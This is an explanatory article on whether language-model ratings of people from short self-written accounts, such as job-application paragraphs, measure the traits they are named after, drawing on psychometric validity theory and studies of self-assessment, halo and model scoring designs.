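# What language models measure when they rate people from short self-written accounts

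## What it means for a rating to measure the right thing

Employers, universities and psychologists have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to rate people from self-accounts. These are short descriptions, written or transcribed, that people give of their own experience, conduct or state. The rating is usually named after a trait or skill, such as conscientiousness or teamwork, but it may not measure that trait or skill. By the 1990s, psychologists had worked out most of the concepts needed to judge whether it does, for use with personality tests and school examinations.

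A job application might ask for about 100 words on a conflict at work. One applicant describes a colleague who kept leaving half-finished orders for the next shift. She raised it with him in private, they drew up a checklist together, and the complaints stopped. A model reads the paragraph and rates her 4 out of 5 for teamwork.

The instructions that produce such a number can be very short. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), an experiment with simulated job interviews, a model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for "clarity, relevance, and depth". But the points on the scale described the person, with a 4 meaning someone who exceeds requirements and demonstrates the competency accurately and consistently. The single number therefore combined the clarity of the answer with the consistency of the person who gave it.

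### From conduct to number

The applicant's 4 is the result of several steps, and things other than her teamwork can affect it at each one. She did something about the half-finished orders. Later she remembers a version of it, chooses to tell this episode rather than another, and puts it into words. The model then turns her words into a number. It has no access to the shift, the colleague or the checklist, so the 4 can reflect her teamwork only as she remembered and described it.

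That leaves three possible explanations for the score. Perhaps the applicant does handle conflict well, and the model detected this from her account. The part of a score that reflects how well a person actually performs is its *performance signal*. Perhaps she writes well, and the model rewarded a tidy story in clean sentences. Or perhaps her wording revealed her dialect, first language or schooling, and the model responded to that. Real scores presumably mix all three, and the proportions matter in practice. Suppose a second applicant did exactly what the first one did, and her paragraph earns a 3. Conduct can't explain the difference, but an employer who sees only a 4 and a 3 can't tell that.

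### Repeatable and still wrong

An obvious check is to run the model again. If the same paragraph gets a 4 on one run and a 2 on the next, the rating is of little use. Psychologists call this repeatability reliability. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between attempts whose methods are as different as possible. It places the two on one continuum, since methods can be more or less independent of each other. Two runs of one model on one paragraph are at the reliability end because they share the text, the instructions and all of the model's tendencies, so agreement between them is evidence of reliability rather than validity.

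A model's ratings can be almost perfectly reliable and still show almost no sign of validity. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a model score 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on regulating AI. It rated each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights and the importance of explainability. Five runs agreed almost completely, with intraclass correlations (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect) above 0.99. The senders had also filled in a survey, and the model's scores correlated with their answers at 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights.

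Part of that gap arose because the prompt in effect measured whether the text discussed safety risks, while the survey measured how concerned the respondent was. Organisations writing to a regulator may also stress things that they would not stress on a form, and business associations showed the widest gap in that direction. The texts were policy submissions rather than self-accounts, and the survey is also an imperfect measure. Still, a hundred more runs would not have exposed a mistake like this mismatch between prompt and survey.

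Testing whether a rating stays the same when the account is reworded is a stricter check than repeating the rating, but it can also mislead. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven model judges on texts with either style edits or minimal changes of substance that should have altered the verdict. The judges scored 0.945 for holding steady under the style edits and 0.319 for responding to the changes of substance. They tended to notice when an edit broadened a claim, but largely missed edits that committed the author to a claim more firmly. The judges were rating texts, not people, but a model that rates teamwork could fail in the same way. Its ratings could stay steady when an applicant rephrases her paragraph, and change almost as little when the paragraph describes worse conduct.

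### Constructs and the evidence for them

Teamwork is what psychologists call a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that we assume their test performance reflects. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Researchers need such evidence when they have no fully adequate criterion, meaning an outcome measured separately from the test, such as later job performance. An employer who only wants to predict that outcome just needs the score to correlate with it. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer need not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, as long as the block test predicts something that matters. Calling the score a measure of teamwork is a further claim that needs more evidence than the correlation.

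Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an imaginary test X, which correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. An investigator proposes that X measures proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The investigator then finds that X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but negligibly with social class and vocational aims. Of the two explanations, only anxiety accounts for all these results. Expectations about what a test should correlate with come from the laws that tie a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of laws a nomological network.

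Campbell and Fiske distinguished two kinds of evidence in a pattern of correlations. Convergent evidence is a correlation with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is a lower correlation with measures of different constructs, and a test can fail by correlating too highly with them. Every test combines a trait with a method of measuring it, so two traits measured the same way will correlate partly for that reason. To see how much, an investigator needs at least two traits and two methods, with all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix of Campbell and Fiske's title. Researchers still build on it. For example, *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* reworks the statistics and keeps the original logic.

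Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 that illustrate the table's use. Schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, not far below the ratings' reliabilities, while the two measures of the same trait correlated only between 0.10 and 0.16. The association test's unreliability lowered the second set of correlations, but the measures were reliable enough to allow correlations of about 0.5. The most likely explanation is halo, the tendency of a rater's general impression to pull ratings of separate qualities together. Each child had probably formed a general opinion of each classmate and rated every trait accordingly. Campbell and Fiske trace the first report of halo to the psychologist E. L. Thorndike, who in 1920 thought a correlation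 of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices was unreasonably high.

Professional recruiters produce similar patterns. In *AVI-Personality* (2026), a dataset of video interviews rather than written accounts, five recruiters rated participants on four competencies, including integrity, and on overall suitability for a management traineeship. A principal component analysis, which looks for the few dimensions that account for most of the variation in ratings, found only one. The researchers interpret it as general interview effectiveness. A halo effect would produce the same result, and under either explanation the integrity ratings contain little information specific to integrity. A model that accurately reproduced these ratings would have the same defect.

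### Too much in the score, or too little

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, held that validity belongs to the meaning people attach to a score, not to the test itself. The same 4 could be a sound judgement of how well the applicant describes a conflict but not of how she behaves in one. Messick named two threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when an assessment is too narrow. One anecdote about one quarrel, for example, leaves out most of what teamwork involves, such as sharing information or covering for an absent colleague. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when people's scores differ because of something other than the construct. Messick specified that this variance is reliable, which means that it recurs on every run and averaging many runs does not remove it.

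Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Poor readers and people with limited English score too low on a test of subject knowledge that demands too much reading, and candidates who have seen some of the material before score too high. Cronbach and Meehl cite the psychometrician Harold Gulliksen's use of coaching to check what a test measures. The claim that it measures intellectual functioning can still stand if coaching improves schoolwork as well as test scores, but the claim is poor if only the scores improve. By the same reasoning, an applicant's teamwork rating should not rise after a course in telling workplace anecdotes if the applicant still treats colleagues the same way.

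Messick calls the question of which variance counts as irrelevant "a tricky and contentious issue". Skill in communicating mathematical ideas contaminates a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of "mathematical power", a broader ability that the standards of American mathematics teachers define to include it. Someone could similarly argue that explaining oneself clearly is part of teamwork, and that is a fair argument for a job that relies on written handovers. Whoever uses the score then has to show that writing a neat anecdote and writing a useful handover note draw on the same skill. The argument is much harder to extend to dialect. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP, 2024) holds that its principles for validating hiring procedures apply equally to procedures that use AI, so automation does not remove the burden of proof.

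Some theorists think this apparatus neglects the simple question of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. According to *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, validation should study how the attribute affects the scores rather than how it relates to other attributes.

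The dispute matters for interpreting the applicant's rating of 4. Suppose that people who write well are also, on average, better colleagues. A model that responded only to the writing would produce scores that correlate with teamwork, and the convergent evidence would look encouraging, even though nobody's conduct had ever influenced a score. On the causal view, these scores don't measure teamwork at all, which seems right. But taken literally, the causal view would also accept a score that teamwork affects slightly and prose affects a lot. Distinguishing that score from a good one requires estimating how large each effect is.

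### A score with two ingredients

The simplest way to supply them is an equation:

score = *a* × performance + *b* × fluency + error

Score, performance and fluency are each standardized to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Performance is how well the person actually does the thing being rated. Fluency is everything in the wording that affects the score but does not depend on performance, whether it comes from practice at writing or from the English the person grew up with. The equation treats performance and fluency as uncorrelated, so *a* is the correlation between score and performance, *b* is the correlation between score and fluency, and *a*² and *b*² are the shares of the variance in scores that performance and fluency explain. When a score is named after a performance, *b*² is the construct-irrelevant share.

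Let *a* be 0.5 and *b* be 0.7. Performance then accounts for 25 percent of the variance, fluency for 49 percent and error for the remaining 26. Now let a human rater read the same paragraphs, with the same two weights and errors independent of the model's. The correlation between two standardized scores is the average of their product, and when one multiplies out the two equations, only the ingredients that both raters share survive the averaging. Performance contributes 0.5 × 0.5 and fluency 0.7 × 0.7:

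0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74

A developer could report 0.74 as good agreement with human judgement. Two-thirds of it would be a shared taste in prose, and each rater would correlate only 0.5 with performance. Nobody can work backwards from the 0.74 either, because very different pairs of raters arrive at it:

| Weight on performance (*a*), both raters | Weight on fluency (*b*), both raters | Correlation between the raters | Correlation of each with performance |
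|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0 |

Selecting models by their agreement with people can even lead to choosing the worse measure. If the human rater still has weights of 0.5 on performance and 0.7 on fluency, a model that ignores fluency and has a weight of 0.7 on performance correlates only 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 with the human. A developer who used agreement to choose between models would reject this one, although it is the better measure by a wide margin.

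Performance and fluency will often be related. If they correlate 0.3, a score with no weight on performance and 0.7 on fluency still correlates 0.21 with performance, because good writers then tend to be good colleagues. The weights can't be observed directly, but separate measures can set limits on them. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a supposed test of creativity, defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16 percent of its reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If it correlates 0.60 with success at a laboratory puzzle that calls for some creativity, about 36 percent can tentatively be attributed to creativity. The true share then lies between 36 and 84 percent. An employer could set similar limits by giving applicants a separate writing test.

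### What agreement with people is worth

Cronbach and Meehl describe the same difficulty with human raters. They imagine an investigator who wants to know whether a patient's habit of counting the dots in a test figure indicates compulsive rigidity, and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings as the criterion. The psychiatrist rates one easy-going patient as rigid and, when asked why, explains that the man leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sample of rigid behavior as straightening blotters. If four such tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, the investigator should conclude that all five measure some common factor. When a model and a human rater have read the same paragraph, the fluency of the writing is an obvious candidate for that factor.

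Cronbach and Meehl acknowledge that measurement always starts from human judgement. Psychologists first valued Binet's intelligence scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils, and only later came to trust the scale over the teachers. Temperature measurement likewise began with the sense of hot and cold. It is therefore reasonable to expect a teamwork rating to show some initial agreement with what people think of the same accounts. But people came to trust the thermometer over touch because of evidence that touch could not supply, such as steady melting points and a regular relation to the pressure of a gas.

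Researchers who rate texts with models often use human experts as the final check. *Stable Personas* (2026) used three models to rate narratives for signs of ADHD, and their ratings agreed at 0.90. The researchers warned that shared model biases could produce such a figure, so they compared the ratings with those of human experts on 20 narratives and found agreement of 0.95. That comparison is evidence against biases specific to models, but it doesn't rule out biases that the experts share. This may matter little for the study's purpose, because there was no real person behind each narrative whom the ratings could misjudge. Language models, including two of the three raters, wrote the narratives while playing a persona, and an expert reader can fairly judge whether a text expresses a persona.

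Suppose an applicant writes 100 words about a shift and a checklist, and a language model rates the applicant's teamwork 4. A human rater who reads the same account knows no more than the model does about what happened. However closely the two agree, their agreement cannot settle whether the 4 measures teamwork, a point researchers first argued over in automated essay scoring. Settling it takes evidence that neither rater gets from the account, such as a record of what the applicant did, or an experiment that changes the account's wording but not the conduct it describes.

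## What people reveal in a short account of themselves

Most short self-accounts mix opinions with reports of events. "I work well with others" is an opinion, while "We drew up a checklist and the complaints stopped" reports events that either happened or didn't. A rater can use both. But people are mediocre judges of their own abilities, so psychologists who design hiring procedures have long tried to get applicants to write about events instead of giving opinions of themselves.

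### How well people judge their own abilities

Most of the evidence on self-knowledge comes from people who rated themselves on numerical scales rather than writing accounts of themselves. Researchers compare these self-ratings with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. In *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, Zell and Krizan (2014) averaged 22 meta-analyses of such comparisons and found a mean correlation of 0.29 between self-rated ability and performance. Mabe and West (1982) had found the same mean in a meta-analysis of 55 studies, although the correlations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.25.

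A correlation of 0.29 means that self-ratings explain about 8 percent of the differences in performance. People judge some of their abilities more accurately than others. The correlation was 0.63 for competence in a language, 0.26 for vocational skills and 0.09 for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions. Zell and Krizan suggest that the correlations differ partly because people get more feedback on some abilities than on others. Language learners constantly find out whether they have used a word correctly, but people seldom get such feedback on how they read faces. They probably get little feedback on their teamwork either, since colleagues rarely tell each other how difficult they are to work with.

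Self-ratings of job performance agree poorly with supervisors' ratings. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) combined data on 37,752 people and found a correlation of 0.22, or 0.34 after correcting for measurement error. In Western samples, employees also rated themselves higher than their supervisors did (d = 0.32). If everyone inflated their rating by the same amount, their ranking would not change, so the low correlation is the bigger problem for anyone comparing applicants. Supervisors make mistakes too, and Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings agreed somewhat more closely with objective tests of performance (0.30) than with other people's evaluations (0.22).

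These figures suggest a limit on how closely some scores can track performance. If a model inferred writers' opinions of their own ability perfectly from their accounts, and used nothing else, its scores would correlate with their performance at about 0.29, just as their opinions do. If its inferences correlated with those opinions at only 0.6, with errors unrelated to performance, the correlation between scores and performance would fall to 0.6 × 0.29, or about 0.17. Zell and Krizan left out self-ratings of personality, so the limit applies to skills such as teamwork and not necessarily to traits such as conscientiousness.

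A reader who looks at the events in an account can in principle judge the writer more accurately than the writer does, because the writer may report something without seeing what it implies. For example, an applicant who thinks highly of her teamwork may proudly describe correcting a colleague in front of the whole shift, which gives the reader a reason to disagree. Connelly and Ones (2010) found that other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted job performance and academic achievement substantially better than self-ratings did. But the reader of a self-account has only what the writer chose to tell, while an observer who knows the person also has evidence that the person did not select.

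Self-assessments are also more accurate when they are specific. Across seven meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, Zell and Krizan found that self-ratings of specific abilities had a correlation of 0.28 with performance, compared with 0.18 for global ones. In their basketball example, a player's estimate of her free-throw shooting should be more accurate than her estimate of her athleticism, because people can define athleticism by whichever sport they are good at. "Teamwork" is at least as open to interpretation. One person may take it to mean meeting deadlines and another being friendly to colleagues, so both can sincerely give themselves the top rating.

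In a news release from Iowa State University (2014), Krizan recommended specific criteria because they lead people to consider what they have done and how it turned out. This supports asking applicants about events, but only indirectly, because the evidence concerns specific ratings rather than descriptions of specific events. Even the better correlation is below 0.3.

### Replacing self-praise with events

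The accomplishment record, which the psychologist L. M. Hough described in a 1984 paper, applies this idea to hiring. According to *Accomplishment Records*, guidance from the US Office of Personnel Management, employers typically choose between four and eight competencies that matter for the job. For each one, the applicant describes a problem she faced, what she did and what resulted, and usually names someone who can confirm the story. A panel of trained raters then compares each story with benchmark examples of behavior at high, medium and low levels of the competency, and the applicant's opinion of herself is not formally part of the score.

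The method is based on the principle that past behavior is the best predictor of future behavior. The accomplishments need not come from similar jobs, and OPM accepts examples from school, volunteering, military service and hobbies. In a cheaper variant, applicants tick off tasks they have performed or rate their own proficiency, but OPM warns that research has not shown some forms of this variant to be valid.

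Interviewers use a similar approach when they ask every candidate the same questions about how they acted in particular situations at work. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues adapted such an interview for a chatbot and drew on two theories of why it should work. Trait activation theory holds that situations bring out the traits relevant to them, so a question about dealing with colleagues should elicit signs of agreeableness. According to the realistic accuracy model, which the psychologist David Funder proposed in 1995, a judge can assess a person's trait correctly only if the person does something relevant to it and the judge has access to that behavior, notices it and interprets it properly.

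The applicant in the half-finished orders example met the first of these conditions by speaking to her colleague in private, and met the second only because she mentioned it. If she had instead written about how much she values communication, no rater could have given her credit for the private talk. A better model can notice and interpret more of what is on the page, but it can't supply details the writer left out.

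Asking applicants for specific events makes it riskier to invent a story, especially if the employer contacts the named witness. OPM describes formal verification as a way to discourage applicants from inflating their stories. But verification would miss a lot of self-promotion. A coworker could confirm that there was a checklist and that the complaints stopped. He might not remember whose idea the checklist was, and he probably couldn't say whether the applicant usually handles conflict that way. She chose one episode from perhaps several years, and presumably not the one that went worst. Her account also still depends on her writing skill, since OPM acknowledges that the method assumes applicants can communicate in writing.

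### The same record, described differently

Two people with identical records may describe those records differently. Exley and Kessler (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, tested this with a task on which the researchers knew each participant's exact performance. Participants answered 20 multiple-choice questions on mathematics and science, then rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they had performed well. They knew that an employer might see one of their self-evaluations, and nothing else, before deciding whether to hire them and what to pay.

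Women rated themselves about 13 points lower than men with the same test score, on a scale where the average answer was 53. Part of the difference came from people misjudging their scores. Across the versions of the experiment that used this test, women answered slightly more questions correctly than men (9.94 against 9.34), but women believed they had answered 8.77 correctly and men 11.05. When Exley and Kessler told participants their exact scores and how they ranked against 100 others, then asked again, the gap shrank to about 7 points.

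By then the men and women being compared had the same scores and knew it, but they still differed in how well they thought they had to perform to agree that they had done well. In the two-ingredient equation, this kind of difference is part of fluency, even though it requires no particular skill with words.

Exley and Kessler also checked whether the gap came from men exaggerating to impress the employer. When they removed the employer, men and women lowered their ratings by nearly the same amount, and the gap was as large as before. The gap disappeared on a test of verbal skills, and almost disappeared when participants evaluated someone else's performance. So women applied a harsher standard only to their own results on a task that people associate with men. Among more than 10,000 school students, the gap was already present in the sixth grade.

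All these results concern ratings on a scale rather than written self-accounts. Exley and Kessler did ask participants to describe their performance in their own words, but they based the main analysis on the ratings because it is hard to measure how positive free text is. *Gender Differences in Self-Promotion and Career Advice* (Megalokonomou, Silva-Goncalves and van Veldhuizen, 2026) comes closer to a rater reading an account. In its experiment, 350 workers took a similar test and evaluated themselves in words and numbers. Then 1,750 advisers each looked at five workers' self-evaluations and recommended either a more or a less ambitious follow-up task. Women were 12 percentage points less likely than men to receive the more ambitious recommendation.

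The gap stayed much the same when advisers had only the verbal self-assessments. It also persisted when they could see the workers' actual scores, which suggests that readers still give weight to a self-description when they have better information. The researchers found no evidence of bias against women, although the advisers could tell the workers' gender from names and avatars. When the researchers told advisers that women tend to undersell themselves, the gap reversed.

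Women do not undersell themselves to this extent everywhere. Koch, Kragl and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of AI Assistance on Self-Promotion*, had 600 people in China write at least 60 words to a potential employer about how they expected to do on a mathematics and logic test. In the group without an AI tool, women then rated themselves only one or two points out of 100 lower than men. The difference was not statistically significant, and the margin of error was small enough to make a 13-point gap unlikely. But participants were predicting their results on a future test rather than describing one they had taken, so the result may be due to the task as well as the country. In the same group, people who wrote more positive texts also rated themselves higher, so the tone of a text evidently reflects some of how writers see themselves.

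Free text can also carry useful information. In two experiments, Römer and Schröder (2025, *Effects of written self-promotion on gender bias and decision quality*) found that written self-promotion slightly improved readers' decisions, if it changed them at all. Women believed they had performed less well than men did, which counted against them, but they could make up for this by writing more modestly and more informatively, so a confident tone is not always an advantage with human readers.

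### What the question asks for

Applicants may not provide evidence of a trait unless they are asked for it. Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, compared prompts written to elicit a particular trait with generic ones. The trait-specific prompts drew out more material relevant to the trait. Scores based on those answers also agreed better with the writers' self-reports on a questionnaire, which the researchers attribute to the extra material.

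The scoring method also mattered. Zero-shot ratings, which come from a general-purpose model given instructions but no scored examples to train on, agreed least with the self-reports. Ratings from fine-tuned models, which are trained on scored examples, agreed most, though every method showed some validity. When Chawota and colleagues instead trained models to predict direct evaluations of the narratives, the correlations averaged 0.83. Models can evidently learn to reproduce judgements of a text's content, which is easier than judging the person who wrote it.

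*The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance* (Li, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Auburn University, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It used models to score 133 people for personality, intellect and emotional intelligence from transcripts of their conversations with a chatbot about their vocational interests. The questions had not been designed to reveal any of these traits. Yet for personality and intellect, the scores agreed with self-reports and distinguished between constructs about as well as scores from purpose-built questions, and sometimes better. The exception was emotional intelligence, which existing predictive models could not infer as well from these transcripts, though large language models did better.

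The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Chawota and colleagues compared trait-specific questions with generic ones, whereas Li's questions were specific but about work preferences, which can also reveal personality. Someone who says she would love to sell houses and would hate to file invoices reveals something about her extraversion, and possibly her orderliness. Emotional intelligence is harder to detect in such an answer, which may be why the predictive models predicted it poorly. That exception fits the view of Chawota and colleagues that relevant content is what counts.

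Li's sample of 133 people is also small for a claim that two kinds of question work equally well. At that size, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.45, so the study could miss a substantial difference between the questions. The transcripts also contain answers to a series of questions, which gives traits more chances to show than a single paragraph about one conflict does. On this evidence, an employer with room for only 100 words should still ask about the quality the score is named after.

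If models can score personality from answers about something else, they may also be relying on how people write. Li's results offer some evidence that the scores reflect more than general fluency. Large language models distinguished between constructs better than the predictive models did, and scores based only on fluency would not distinguish between them at all. But both studies compared the models' scores with questionnaires that the writers had filled in about themselves, so agreement shows that a model has recovered how people see themselves, not necessarily how they behave. A stronger comparison would have the same people answer both kinds of question at equal length, and check the scores against ratings from their coworkers.

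### When there is room for only one event

An accomplishment record gives raters a detailed story for each of four to eight competencies, while a 100-word paragraph has room for only one brief story. Sylvara and colleagues found that short answers with little context limited scoring accuracy, and their chatbot drew fewer words from people than human interviewers had.

Brevity also makes the content of different accounts more alike. If an employer asks about a conflict at work, nearly every applicant will describe one that ended well, and 100 words leave little room for details that would show whether the applicant handled it skillfully or got lucky. The rater still has to give different people different scores, and if the events barely differ, the differences in score have to come from something else, most obviously the wording.

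The fewer events an account describes, the more its style can influence a reader's judgment. Suppose a reader weights each piece of evidence by how informative it seems, and treats the style of the whole account as being as informative as one event. Style then gets half the weight if the account describes one event, a quarter if it describes three, and a tenth if it describes nine. These proportions are only illustrative, but any reader who relies on style when there is little other evidence will behave in roughly this way.

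Describing more events would help less if the reader's impression of each one depends on the prose. All of a writer's stories would sound a little better or worse than they should, depending on how well the person writes. Averaging over the stories reduces the influence of luck in any one episode but, like averaging over repeated runs, does not remove the effect of style. A longer account would then produce a more stable score that reflects performance and style in the same proportions as before.

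## How a model turns an account into a number

Developers can build a scorer for self-written accounts in four main ways. They can ask a general-purpose model directly for a rating, give it a rubric, use a statistical formula to combine its scores for separate features, or train it on accounts that people have scored. Style can affect the number in all four designs, but at different steps.

### Asking for a rating directly

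The simplest design is a zero-shot rating with no criteria. *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026) tested nine models this way on answers to interview questions. The prompt tells the model to act as an interviewer at a named company and includes the question and the answer. It asks for about 200 words of feedback followed by one of five ratings, from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire", without defining a good answer.

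A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on all the text so far. When the next token should be the rating, it might give a probability of 0.6 to a 4, 0.3 to a 3 and 0.1 to a 5. Most software then picks a single token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) instead averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, which would give 3.8 in this example.

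The probabilities depend on the whole account, including its grammar and vocabulary. No step separates what the applicant did from how she described it. If the model is given no criteria, its training alone determines how much each counts.

### Adding a rubric

A rubric lists criteria and describes what each score means. Its wording can make style affect the score, as in the prompt from *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* that included a question about clarity. Removing the mention of clarity would help, but the model would still have to interpret the account to score conduct. If one criterion is whether the applicant dealt with a conflict directly, the model has to infer this from her sentences, and a vague or ungrammatical sentence may lower her score even if she did.

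A model's earlier ratings can also influence its later ones when it scores several criteria in one response. It generates each token from all the text before it, so a high rating for communication can affect the rating for teamwork that follows. *Towards Smarter Hiring* (2025), for example, used a single prompt to have models score transcripts of spoken interviews from 0 to 5 on every criterion, identify errors and suggest improvements.

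### Scoring features and weighing them

In the third design, a model scores an account on features such as "raised the problem in private", and a regression finds the weights that best predict some outcome from those scores. Anyone can inspect the weights. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) report in *Inside the Scorer* that the Duolingo English Test restricts each model-derived score to one component of writing skill, so the score can affect the total only through that component.

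Style can still affect the number at three steps. The list of features may include a stylistic one, such as "well structured". The model may give a higher score for "initiative" when the prose is better. And if the regression learns its weights from human ratings, it will favor features that correlate with the style the raters liked. Learning the weights from measured job performance avoids that last problem, unless style happens to correlate with performance in the sample.

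Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, tested how well models separate features. They generated 200 artificial cover letters with 16 known job-relevant attributes, such as years of experience, that varied almost independently. In one method, GPT-5.4 read all the letters and proposed features, and a smaller model scored the letters on them. These features tracked 13 of the 16 attributes. A second method, which compared letters in pairs and combined the comparisons statistically, tracked all 16, and its score for each attribute was less affected by the others. Real applicants would be a harder test because their attributes tend to be correlated.

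Features can also be less informative than they sound. Arnaudo and colleagues used 29 features to predict which of two replies had changed someone's mind in Reddit debates, which are not people's accounts of themselves. The predictions were right 62.6 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for word count alone, and the margins of error overlapped.

### Training on scored examples

To fine-tune a scorer, developers show a model many accounts with their scores and adjust its internal parameters until its predictions are close to those scores. They don't have to specify what the model should look for, and it can learn to use anything in the text that predicts the scores. If the people who gave the scores favored good writers, the model can learn to score good writing higher.

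Later job performance is a better training target than recruiters' ratings or self-report questionnaires, but a model trained on it may still use writing style as a shortcut. That shortcut could fail for applicants who write differently from the people in the training data. Unlike a regression on named features, the model has no list of weights that would reveal the shortcut.

### One control for several criteria

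A rubric with separate criteria is useful only if the model applies them separately. Huang and colleagues looked for evidence of this inside 25 small open models while the models scored 75 responses to an English writing test for Taiwanese college students. The responses were short factual answers, opinion emails and essays, not self-accounts, but the short answers were about 47 words long, as brief as many self-accounts.

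The researchers first checked whether a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, contained information about human raters' scores. For each layer of each model, they fitted a regression that predicted the human score from the activations at the point where the model would write its own score, then tested it on responses left out of the fitting. At the best layer, the regression explained on average 43 percent of the variance (R²) in human scores for the short answers, 63 percent for emails of about 117 words, and 77 percent for essays of about 214 words. After a correction for searching many layers, the result beat chance in all 25 models for the essays but in only nine for the short answers.

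Next, the researchers had another model rewrite 26 good responses to make each one worse on one criterion, such as grammar or cohesion. The average difference in activations between the originals and the worsened versions gave a "direction" for that criterion. In the emails and essays, the grammar direction was more similar to the grammar direction from other tasks than to the directions for other criteria. In the short answers, the criteria were not separate in this way, and grammar was statistically indistinguishable from spelling and punctuation.

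The researchers then added these directions to the activations while the models scored the worsened responses, a technique called steering. If the models applied the criteria separately, the grammar direction should have raised the score of a response with damaged grammar more than the vocabulary direction did. But on average, the matching direction raised scores by only 0.007 points more than the others, less than 2 percent of its effect. Steering on spelling and punctuation moved scores most, whichever criterion the rewriting had damaged, while steering on the relevance of arguments had no detectable effect. Even in the longer responses, where the models represented the criteria separately, they did not apply them separately when scoring.

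The evidence on short answers is limited because there were only 21 of them, and human raters had marked them on a coarser scale. The weaker signal may therefore come from having less data as well as less text. The rewriting was also imperfect, since adding spelling errors to a short answer can make its grammar look worse too. All 25 models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and had at most about 10 billion parameters. Their own scores had a median correlation of only 0.41 with human scores. The result was much the same in the seven models that agreed best with people, but the larger instruction-tuned models that employers are likely to use may separate the criteria better.

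### Halo in people and models

Huang and colleagues note that a control shared across ratings might accurately imitate human raters, whose general impression of a writer can affect every rating they give. A model can produce the same pattern, called a halo effect, if all its ratings respond to the same features of the text or if earlier ratings influence later ones. But correlated ratings don't prove a halo effect, because people with good grammar often do have good vocabularies.

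Bannò and colleagues showed how halo can mislead developers who judge a model by its agreement with people. They used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, that people had rated for overall quality and ten specific qualities. GPT-4.1's ratings of the complexity of the language correlated 0.848 with the human ratings of complexity. Its ratings of overall quality correlated more strongly with those same human complexity ratings, at 0.927. For willingness to communicate, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.340 to 0.910 when GPT-4.1 rated overall quality instead.

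A developer could therefore have obtained much better agreement on willingness without measuring willingness, because the human scores for these qualities correlated at 0.97 or more with those for overall quality. The raters gave the overall score first, which may have influenced their scores for the individual qualities (a halo effect), but the qualities may also be closely related in learners' writing.

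It is still unclear whether models are more prone to halo than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared 12 models with trained human raters of student essays. It measured halo as the correlation that remained between ratings after allowing for overall quality. The first comparison suggested somewhat more halo in the models, but the models and people had rated different essays on different criteria. When both rated the same essays on the same criteria, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

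In Sunkavalli's test of six cheaper models, asking for each rating in a separate call reduced halo by about half, from a median correlation of 0.31 to 0.16. Separate calls stop one rating from influencing the next, so they are a sensible precaution for an employer who wants a profile of several skills. But polished prose can still raise every rating, because each call includes the same account.

### Repeated ratings and different models

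*Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* comes closer to the hiring case. It had nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rate ten sample answers from a popular interview-preparation guide, repeating each setting 10 to 50 times. The answers are first-person accounts like those applicants give, though no applicant submitted them. Of 4,600 ratings, 77 percent were "Leaning Hire", fewer than 1 percent were "Strong Hire" and none were "No Hire". The study calls this scale collapse and calculates that the five-point scale worked like one with about two points.

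Some of the bunching may be justified, because all ten answers came from a guide to answering well. Testing whether models can use the whole scale would require bad answers too. But if most of an employer's applicants submit competent paragraphs, their ratings may bunch in the same way, and small differences in wording could decide who gets the rarer "Hire".

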